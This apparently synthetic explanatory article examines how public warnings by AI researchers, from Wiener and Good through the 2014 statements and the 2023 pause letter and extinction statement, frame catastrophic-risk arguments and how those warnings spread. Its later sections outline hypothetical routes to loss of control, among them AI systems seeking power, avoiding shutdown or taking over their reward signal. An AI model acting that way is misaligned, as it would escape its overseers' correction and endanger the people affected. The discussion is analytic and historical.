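# How public warnings by leading AI researchers shape the framing of catastrophic-risk arguments

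## What a public warning is and how its effects can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Since 1960 some of the field's best-known scientists have publicly warned that such systems could one day do enormous damage. In recent years journalists, politicians and voters have come to talk about AI in similar terms. It is difficult to say how much of this change the warnings caused, because the technology was changing at the same time.

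A public warning by a leading researcher is a statement to people outside the field in which someone with a recognized record in AI claims that the technology could cause harm on a very large scale. The term "leading" is loose, since prizes, citations and senior posts at AI companies all count toward it. None of these makes a person an expert on epidemics, war or politics, which many of the feared scenarios involve.

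Warnings come in several forms, which differ mainly in how much argument reaches the audience. An open letter runs to a few paragraphs, usually asks for something, and has to be worded so that many people will sign it. A one-sentence statement is the extreme case. In May 2023 many of the most notable people in AI signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence, quoted in full in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contains no reasons. In an interview the researcher can give reasons and hedge them, but an editor picks the headline. Researchers who testify face legislators, who can ask hostile questions and write laws. Someone who resigns in protest gives up a salary and inside access, which is evidence of sincerity but not of being right.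 A scientific paper offers the most evidence to the fewest readers, and works as a public warning only if someone publicizes it beyond specialists. These forms can overlap, as when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 and explained his fears in a newspaper interview.

Speakers also warn of different kinds of risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, from which recovery may be possible. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. If machines permanently took over every important decision, that would be an existential loss even if nobody died and everyone lived comfortably. Evidence that AI could help cause such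 an epidemic is not by itself evidence that humanity could permanently lose power over its future.

### Four premises

Most warnings rest on the same four-premise argument, although few speakers state all of it. The capability premise is that AI systems will surpass humans at most tasks that give power. The timing premise is that this will happen soon, or before safeguards are ready. The control premise is that people may be unable to direct or stop such systems. The harm premise is that misuse or loss of control could kill or disempower people on a very large scale.

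A hypothetical case shows why claims about capability, timing, control and harm should be kept separate. A researcher announces that a new system can do a month of programming work unaided, which she had not expected for another six years. This gives her audience a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but no information about whether people could switch them off. Suppose one listener assigns a probability of 80% to capability, 50% to timing if capability holds, 30% to a loss of control if both hold, and 50% to mass harm if control is lost. The product is 6%. The announcement raises his timing figure to 90%, which raises the total to about 11%. A second listener agrees with him on everything except control, to which she assigns 1%. Her total rises from 0.2% to a little under 0.4%. Both listeners believe the warning, but their totals still differ because they disagree about control.

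The argument about misuse is shorter because it does not depend on AI escaping human control. A system that obeys its user perfectly can still help that user build a weapon. A researcher who warns of both bioterrorism and runaway machines in one interview has therefore made two arguments, and answering one does not answer the other.

### Framing

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. In his account, a frame can define a problem, name its causes, pass a moral judgment and propose a remedy. American news coverage of the cold war did all four when it presented a foreign civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side. A frame need not do all four, and a single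 sentence can do more than one.

The sentence of May 2023 defines the problem as extinction and indicates its gravity by comparing it with nuclear war. It names no company, government or method of building AI as the cause. As a remedy, the signatories asked only that the problem be given priority. Leaving out a cause and a specific remedy probably made the sentence easier to sign, but it also left journalists and politicians free to supply their own. This is one way a warning can lose its original meaning as it spreads.

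Entman illustrates the power of frames with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the sure option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. This result applies only loosely to AI warnings. Kahneman and Tversky changed the wording but not the facts, whereas a researcher who warns of extinction usually makes new claims as well as changing the emphasis, so people who change their minds may be responding to new information rather than to the framing.

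A frame's omissions matter as much as its emphasis. Entman observes that before the Gulf War, American news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He also cautions that readers may not adopt a text's frame, because they already have ideas of their own.

Sociologists call the competition between rival frames a framing contest. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used interviews with AI professionals and software analysis of newspaper articles and Twitter posts to identify three contests over AI: whether its abilities are designed from the top down or emerge from scale, whether a system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development or speed it up. A researcher's public warning enters contests that are already under way.

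### The social amplification of risk

Framing describes a message, while the theory of the social amplification of risk describes how experts, media and institutions strengthen or weaken a risk signal as they pass it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why hazards that specialists rate as minor sometimes upset a whole society. Their standard example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which they thought unlikely to kill anyone but which brought stricter regulation and wider public opposition to nuclear power.

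The process starts with a signal, which may be an accident or information about a hazard. For AI, the signal has often been an expert's statement.

The signal then passes through scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends, which Kasperson and his co-authors call amplification stations. Each station drops some of the message, stresses other parts, attaches symbols and sends on a new version. Heavy coverage can amplify a risk whatever the content, and so can dispute, drama and words with strong associations. People are more likely to notice and believe a message from a group of Nobel laureates, and in the short run prestige can make up for weak factual support.

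The public then responds according to what people take the signal to mean. The 1988 article lists events and the messages that people may read into them, and two entries fit AI closely. The public may conclude that managers are hiding the risk when officials resign "in conscience", and that experts do not understand the hazard when scientists dispute a finding. If that is right, an open quarrel among AI researchers could raise public concern even where half of them are trying to calm it.

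The response to an event has secondary effects, such as political pressure, new rules, higher insurance costs and lost trust, which can reach people who had no part in the event. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, hurting rival French producers as well as Swiss ones.

Kasperson and colleagues give attenuation, in which people shrug off serious hazards such as smoking or radon gas in the home, the same standing as amplification. Although the word "amplification" suggests that the public exaggerates, they reject the idea of a true risk that society then distorts. The theory therefore cannot be used to judge whether a given level of alarm about AI is too high. Its standing as a theory is also in doubt, and it is best used as a list of places to look for effects. *The social amplification of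 risk framework*, a literature review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), calls it a conceptual framework and reports some critics' complaint that it cannot be tested. The review adds that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how coverage changes minds.

One of its applications shows that the measured effect can depend on which attitudes researchers ask about, and when. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarizes work by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, where worrying but unpublished research had set off a wave of news stories. The public came to see more risk and less benefit in the food. As coverage declined, perceived risk appeared to fall again, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. A survey taken after the coverage declined that asked only about risk would have missed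 this lasting change.

### p(doom)

Journalists often reduce a researcher's position to a single number, p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums and reached newspapers in 2023. People use it for different outcomes and time spans, so two researchers who give the same number may not be equally worried.

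Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making its systems do what people intend, said in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. The philosopher Toby Ord also gives a figure of about 10%, but his covers the next hundred years and includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. Spread evenly, 10% is about 1% a year over a decade and about 0.1% a year over a century. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies roughly ten times the annual risk, and for a narrower and worse outcome.

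The same person may give different probabilities for different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated about a 20% chance of extinction as a result of building powerful AI and about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building it. Some speakers also make their estimates conditional, for instance on somebody first building a machine far more capable than any human. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which outcome, period or condition it applies to.

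### Cause and coincidence

Warnings, news coverage and public concern about AI can rise together even if the public never hears the warnings. When a company releases a startling new model, some researchers may become alarmed and speak out. Members of the public may try the model and become alarmed on their own, while editors order more stories about AI and ask researchers for comment. Incidents can have the same effect. Public concern can also lead to more warnings, because it gives journalists a reason to seek out worried experts. Showing that a warning mattered therefore requires some idea of what would have happened without it, and the available methods differ mostly in how well they provide that.

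Media counts can show what appeared and when, but they provide little evidence of a warning's effect. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, experts and political leaders took up more of the coverage, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. That last change is hard to attribute to the researchers' warnings, because the later six months include ChatGPT, its more capable successor GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement. Ryazanov and colleagues say they do not establish causality. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, cites research that found a similar pattern,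 with news coverage of generative AI spiking around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

Interviews get closer than questionnaires to how people reason, and they can turn up explanations that no questionnaire would have offered. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and spoke to 13 people in both rounds. Unease about the pace of change was already common among interviewees in 2021 and grew after the release of ChatGPT and similar systems. One man who worked on AI policy said in 2023 that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". Interviews like these cannot measure how common a view is, especially here, because the interviewees came from the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn. People are also not always right about what changed their minds.

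Repeated polls of representative samples can show how common a view is and whether it is spreading, but not why. Surveying the same people before and after a warning can help identify the cause, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates the limits of this method. The event was a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Only an evening separated the two surveys, so outside news is unlikely to explain the changes. But the study had no comparison group, some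 attendees may have given the answer the event seemed to encourage, and an audience with an initial median estimate of 50% is very different from the general public.

Random assignment deals with the comparison problem. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave American adults one of five reading packets and asked for their views before and after; 815 participants passed the reading checks. Four packets were neutral explainers. Two of these described AI systems as if they were people, but this wording made little or no difference to readers' views. The fifth packet, which 97 of the 815 read, contained excerpts from published articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI. It shifted opinions substantially in a single sitting, which is good evidence that a written warning can change minds immediately. Hou and colleagues included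 this packet mainly to check that their method could detect a shift, and they did not test whether the change lasts. The result also does not isolate the effect of a famous name. An experimenter could measure that by giving two groups the same text and telling only one of them that a leading researcher wrote it.

For governments and companies, the best evidence that a warning had an effect is usually a document in which the decision-makers give the warning as their reason, because researchers cannot assign some parliaments to hear a warning and others to miss it. Even these documents have to be read with some suspicion, since politicians also cite famous scientists to support things they had already decided to do.

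## Warnings before ChatGPT, 1960 to 2022

The main arguments in today's warnings are more than sixty years old. Two mathematicians, Norbert Wiener and Irving John Good, set them out between 1959 and 1965 for readers who were mostly scientists, and it was 2014 before famous people carried them to a mass audience. Even Wiener and Good were not the first to be uneasy. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people would feel "greatly humbled" by machines that thought better than they did, even if they could still turn off the power, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*

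### Wiener and Good

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who wrote it. The program adjusted the weights it gave to pieces and positions based on its past wins and losses, so its author could not foresee its strategy.

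Wiener worried about machines' speed as well as their originality. People may eventually understand everything a machine does, but a fast machine can finish its task long before they do. Being able to switch it off then helps little, because nobody knows in time that they should. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

Wiener also warned about machines that follow instructions literally. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a fast and irreversible process had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was nuclear war. Programmers would have to train a machine on war games, because enough real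 nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a win on points even if the nation did not survive.

Wiener's argument combines the control premise with one route to mass harm. It does not need the capability premise, because a machine only has to be faster than people at one important task. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level for a long time. He also offered no timing premise. He reported that friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast himself.

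Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, supplied the capability premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He also supplied a timing premise, that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but if he was right about the explosion, people would have little time to react once the first machine existed.

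Good's argument is weakest in the step from "better" to "explosion". If the first machine is 10% better than its human designers and each generation improves on the last by another 10%, the machines are more than 100 times as capable as those designers after 50 generations. If better designs instead become harder to find, and each gain is half the previous one, progress levels off at about 21% above the human starting point. Good's definition is consistent with both outcomes, and his critics and followers have argued ever since about which would happen.

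Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper's famous passage usually leave out this opening. They often also drop the passage's final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had been blunter in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

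In a biographical note for a 1998 award, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Although Good was one of the field's most quoted thinkers, his warning had no public effect until Barrat, a journalist, found the note after Good's death among papers that his assistant had kept.

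### The new audience of 2014 and 2015

For decades newspapers rarely wrote about AI in terms of existential risk. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database and found that the phrase first appeared alongside AI in a British newspaper in 2007. In 2014 much more famous people took up the subject. In an article prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence* and published in *The Independent* on May 1, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

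The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. His best-known illustration, devised in 2003, is a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. It combines Wiener's bottle factory with Good's ultraintelligence. Bostrom's machine is clever enough to prevent anyone from stopping it, whereas the owner of the bottle factory loses only his money because he can eventually stop the line.

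The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter on August 3 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". An earlier interview in which he mentioned the same worry had drawn little attention, according to the business website Emerj. In December Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* includes both statements, along with a milder one by the Microsoft founder Bill Gates. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) credited Musk, Hawking and Bostrom with setting the media "buzzing".

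None of these remarks came with much argument. In his sentence, Hawking stated the harm premise without explaining how machines would become capable or escape control. Those who compared AI with nuclear weapons likened it to a danger people already took seriously, and the signatories of the 2023 statement would use the comparison again.

Russell was a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. His main achievement before 2022 was probably to make the subject respectable among his colleagues. In his endorsement of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns about control, and he contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Yoshua Bengio, who had just won computing's highest prize for work on neural networks, called the book essential reading. Publishers ask for such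 praise and print only the useful parts. Still, Pearl says that he changed his mind and that the book was the reason, which is more than most evidence about the influence of warnings provides.

The first open letter to attract wide attention was also the mildest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015 and made it public on January 12. More than 150 people had signed by then, including Hawking, Musk, Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. In four paragraphs, they said that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty and asked for research on how to gain its benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". A twelve-page supplement covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs, and discussed loss of control over superintelligent machines only near the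 end.

Tegmark got the text he wanted, one that people on both sides could accept. The signatories included Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that one-sided coverage of the risks was giving his field a bad name. A signature was therefore not evidence that the signer expected a catastrophe. Little of this appeared in the headlines. The BBC announced that experts had pledged "to rein in AI research", when they had asked for more research of a particular kind. The *Financial Times* ran the headline "Scientists and investors warn on AI" above a story that described the letter as balanced. In a second letter that summer, Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists did warn of a danger, an arms race between governments, and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Their argument did not depend on machines escaping human control.

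### Twitter and the newspapers

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) is the most direct study of these statements' effect. Neri and Cozman collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when the public began to associate AI with risk, and with which kinds of risk. They interpreted the results using the theory of the social amplification of risk. Existential risk dominated AI's image, and it became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They concluded that experts caused this perception by taking public positions, and that experts had up to then changed the perception of risk more than any actual disaster had. They also mention new institutes, new companies and a White House policy initiative as secondary effects.

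The negative half of that conclusion is stronger. The stock market had accidents with automated trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010 and in a costly software failure at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, but the association with existential risk came only later. There was also no AI disaster in late 2014 that could explain it.

The positive half rests mostly on timing, which fits only partly. Hawking's BBC interview fell in the right quarter, but the *Independent* article and Musk's tweet came months earlier. Perhaps the public needed to hear the message several times, or from a broadcaster as large as the BBC. Machine learning was also advancing quickly, and films about dangerous machines were in cinemas. Neri and Cozman did not trace how the message spread from one user to another, which they say would require a network analysis. Without one, it is hard to tell whether people were repeating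 Hawking or reacting to the same things that had alarmed him.

Some of these "experts" were not AI researchers: Hawking was a cosmologist, and Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls such people "expanding experts" because their authority in one field had stretched to cover another. He found few AI specialists in the debates of 2014 to 2018, and traced the influence of the expanding experts' statements on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos agrees with Neri and Cozman that prominent speakers mattered, but disagrees about what made them prominent. If he is right, the events of 2014 are good evidence that famous people have influence, but much weaker evidence that AI researchers do.

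Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to 2016. They filtered more than three million articles down to about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism and mark any hopes and fears it expressed. Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but by 2016 the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

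That last figure needs care because it rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three raters saw it. When they checked this rule on mentions of military AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern.

Coverage of AI began to rise five years before Hawking and Musk spoke, and Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear. They note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz himself helped organize that meeting, and the supplement to the 2015 letter quoted his concerns. His own data suggest that AI researchers had helped start the public discussion before the famous warnings of 2014.

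In Nerlich's database, English-language articles that mention both AI and "existential risk" increased markedly only from around 2017. The three dates are compatible because the studies counted different things. The rise from 2009 is in the share of one newspaper's articles that mention AI at all, while Nerlich counted only articles that used a technical phrase, which Hawking had not used in his sentence to the BBC. Twitter users may also have reacted faster than editors. A reader who knew only one of these studies could easily attribute the rise in attention to the wrong event.

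Twitter posts about AI also expressed more positive than negative emotion, according to Manikonda and Kambhampati's *Tweeting AI* (2017), which analyzed posts from February 2017. This was true of both ordinary users and people with AI expertise. Manikonda and Kambhampati describe the experts as more negative, which is true of the raw scores, but the experts used more emotional language of both kinds. Their ratio of positive to negative emotion was about 5.4 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 for ordinary users. Ordinary users wrote most about how automation would affect the future. Existential risk could dominate the public's idea of AI's dangers even while most people were discussing other topics.

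### The critics

Many AI researchers thought this attention was a mistake. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that prominent people in the field found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from AI's nearer-term benefits and moral problems, and that Etzioni had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex". Some critics had professional reasons to dislike excitement of any kind. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, says that researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters", when they lost funding because inflated expectations had collapsed.

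The best-known objection was that the danger was too far off to work on. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and overcrowd it, but nobody had yet set foot there, and he did not see how anyone could usefully work on the problem. Ng was disputing the timing premise and claiming that early safety research would be wasted. He could argue this without denying that machines might eventually surpass people. The World Economic Forum article cites a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human jobs at some point this century, though they thought it very hard to say when.

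Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, criticized the forecasters' methods in a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He argued that when people see a machine perform one task, they credit it with the understanding a human performer would have. The image-labelling software of the time could report that a photograph showed people playing Frisbee, but unlike a person, it could not say roughly how far a Frisbee flies or whether you can eat one. Brooks also warned against assuming that exponential growth continues, and against stories in which a superintelligence arrives in a world that has otherwise stayed the same. His criticisms weaken particular reasons for expecting powerful AI soon, but they do not show that it is far away. He also listed underestimating a technology's long-run effects as an error.

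In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker questioned Musk's sincerity, saying that if Musk were serious he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied, as Fortune (2018) reported, that Pinker had confused a car's narrow software with general AI, which would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", meaning a goal with no natural stopping point. The distinction is sound and rebuts Pinker's joke, but it does not show that anyone would build such a system or give it such a goal.

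Later progress weakened the argument that the danger was too distant to worry about. In 2015 *The New Yorker* wrote that AI systems were barely able to guide robots to open doors. In 2017 DeepMind announced a program that had mastered the board game Go from the rules alone, although Brooks could fairly answer that a board game is not the real world. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) still described superintelligence as seeming "decades away", and reported the worriers' reply that people should think about the consequences before it was too late. ChatGPT appeared less than eight years after Ng's remark about Mars and let anyone converse with a machine on almost any subject.

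The practical half of Ng's argument weakened the most. By early 2023 OpenAI's researchers had trained GPT-4 to refuse some dangerous requests and could compare it with a version without this training, which answered them readily. Researchers could now test methods of control on working systems, but progress in capability did not show whether those methods would work on much more capable machines.

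In *Nature* in 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study the social effects and the law of AI, argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. One of their examples was software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study how such systems affect the people subjected to them, at every stage from design to use. Their objection did not assume that advanced AI was far off, and faster progress does not weaken it, because more systems are then used in courts, hospitals and offices.

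## The researchers' warnings of 2023 and the arguments they used

Many of the warnings that politicians still quote date from ten weeks in the spring of 2023. Two non-profits each published an open letter, and in the weeks between the letters Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio explained why powerful AI might be much closer than they had thought. They were the two most-cited computer scientists in the world and had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT, so skeptics could not dismiss them as outsiders to the field, as they could Hawking and Musk in 2014.

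### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated eight days later, asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. It said governments should impose the pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree.

The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, under which a system would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not want to stop AI research in general. Their requests to governments included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on machine-made content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

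The letter's drafters made their case mostly through questions. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda or automate every job, including the fulfilling ones. They also asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilization. Propaganda and unemployment do not require superhuman machines, so a reader could accept those two concerns while rejecting the premise that AI could surpass humans. To support the concern about control, the drafters claimed that laboratories were already racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". As evidence of how far AI had come, they cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in the model.

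"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, argued that companies should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. The letter did not claim that a catastrophe was likely, and someone who thinks disaster improbable can still accept the rule if the stakes are high enough.

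The proposed six-month pause was harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the safeguards it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate instead of racing, and suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. It cited as a precedent the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, which led to safety rules at a conference in Asilomar. The comparison is imperfect because many of the biologists who called for that halt worked in the field and could stop their own experiments, whereas few of the pause letter's signatories controlled a training run at OpenAI or Google.

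### Hinton's reasons

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly before he resigned. The newspaper reported his departure on May 1, in the article that first carried his warning. He complained the same day that the article implied he had left in order to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

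One of Hinton's main arguments was that identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. A company can run thousands of copies, give each one different material to learn from, and combine the resulting changes to the weights, so that every copy gains what any of them has learned. People cannot share knowledge this way. A physicist has to put hers into sentences, and her students need years to absorb it. Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people who all instantly knew whatever one of them had learned.

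Hinton was also surprised by how well language models such as GPT-4 reasoned. These programs learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. He had long regarded explaining why a joke is funny as a test of understanding, and one of Google's models could do it. He conceded that GPT-4 still reasoned less well than a person.

Hinton took these results more seriously after comparing the size of language models with that of the brain. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any one person. He inferred that digital networks might have a better way of learning than the brain does, though he had assumed the opposite for decades. GPT-4's knowledge may instead come from the amount of text it was trained on, which was more than anyone could read in many lifetimes.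 Hinton answered that trained models can learn a new task from a few examples, as people do.

These observations changed his forecast. In a remark that the Center for AI Safety circulated in its newsletter, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. In a television interview in March, while still at Google, he had given his old estimate for general-purpose AI as 20 to 50 years and his new one as 20 years or less. Both remarks describe a large revision, though they may refer to slightly different things. They also show that a researcher's memory of an old forecast is an imprecise baseline for measuring how surprised he is.

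Hinton's points about copying and reasoning support the capability premise, and his shorter forecast supports the timing premise. He had less to say about control. He argued that a system able to set its own subgoals may make gaining power one of them, because power helps with almost any task, and that people could not be sure of controlling something cleverer than themselves. He also feared deliberate misuse. A critic can accept everything he said about copying and still expect people to remain in charge. Hinton advised companies not to scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them, which is close to the request he had not signed.

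### Bengio's reasons

Bengio's view changed less. He had praised Russell's book on the control problem in 2019, and he advised the drafters of the pause letter as well as signing it. In 2023 he mainly revised his sense of how much time was left. He argued that AI had now passed the Turing test, meaning a machine could converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, was still citing that argument in September in an interview for *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). In July Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

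Bengio set out the rest of his reasoning in a May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He began with two hypotheses. The first is that the brain is a biological machine, so it must be possible to build a machine with human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it would also have the advantages of digital hardware, such as fast communication with other computers. He concluded that such a system could do catastrophic harm if it acted on its own toward goals that left out human welfare.

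He then described how a machine might come to have such goals. Someone might deliberately give it destructive goals. A well-meaning programmer might choose a harmless goal that the machine could serve best by gaining power or avoiding shutdown, which is a more dangerous version of Wiener's bottle factory. A machine trained with rewards might take control of the reward. Competition might also favor machines that protect their own survival, whatever their makers intended.

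Bengio's argument covers all four premises and gives more reasons than Hinton's for the control premise. It also depends on the assumption that people will build systems that pursue goals in the world. Bengio recognized this and proposed building AI that answers scientific questions without acting on the answers. If everyone did that, it would rule out most of the ways he thought disaster could happen. He doubted that everyone would, because a system that acts is more useful to a company or an army than one that only advises. His doubt was about economics and politics, and neither he nor Hinton was an expert in those fields.

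### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, became the year's best-known warning. It placed the risk of extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a letter. According to TechYes, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to push a menu of 30 policies because that "dilutes the message".

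The short text attracted people whom the pause letter had not. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran the companies that a pause would have stopped, and all three signed the Statement. In April Altman had complained that the pause letter was "missing most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates had declined to support the letter, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, but he signed the Statement eight weeks later. His case suggests that the call for a pause had discouraged people from signing the letter, although Hinton's resignation had also made the subject more respectable in the meantime. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and more than 350 others signed the Statement, but Meta's leaders did not.

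The pause letter performs all four of the framing functions that Entman listed. Its signatories defined the problem as a set of harms ranging from propaganda to loss of control, blamed a race between laboratories, argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and proposed a halt followed by regulation. The Statement is much barer, with no date, probability or mechanism, so a supporter of stricter laws and an executive who wanted to keep building could both sign it without resolving their disagreement.

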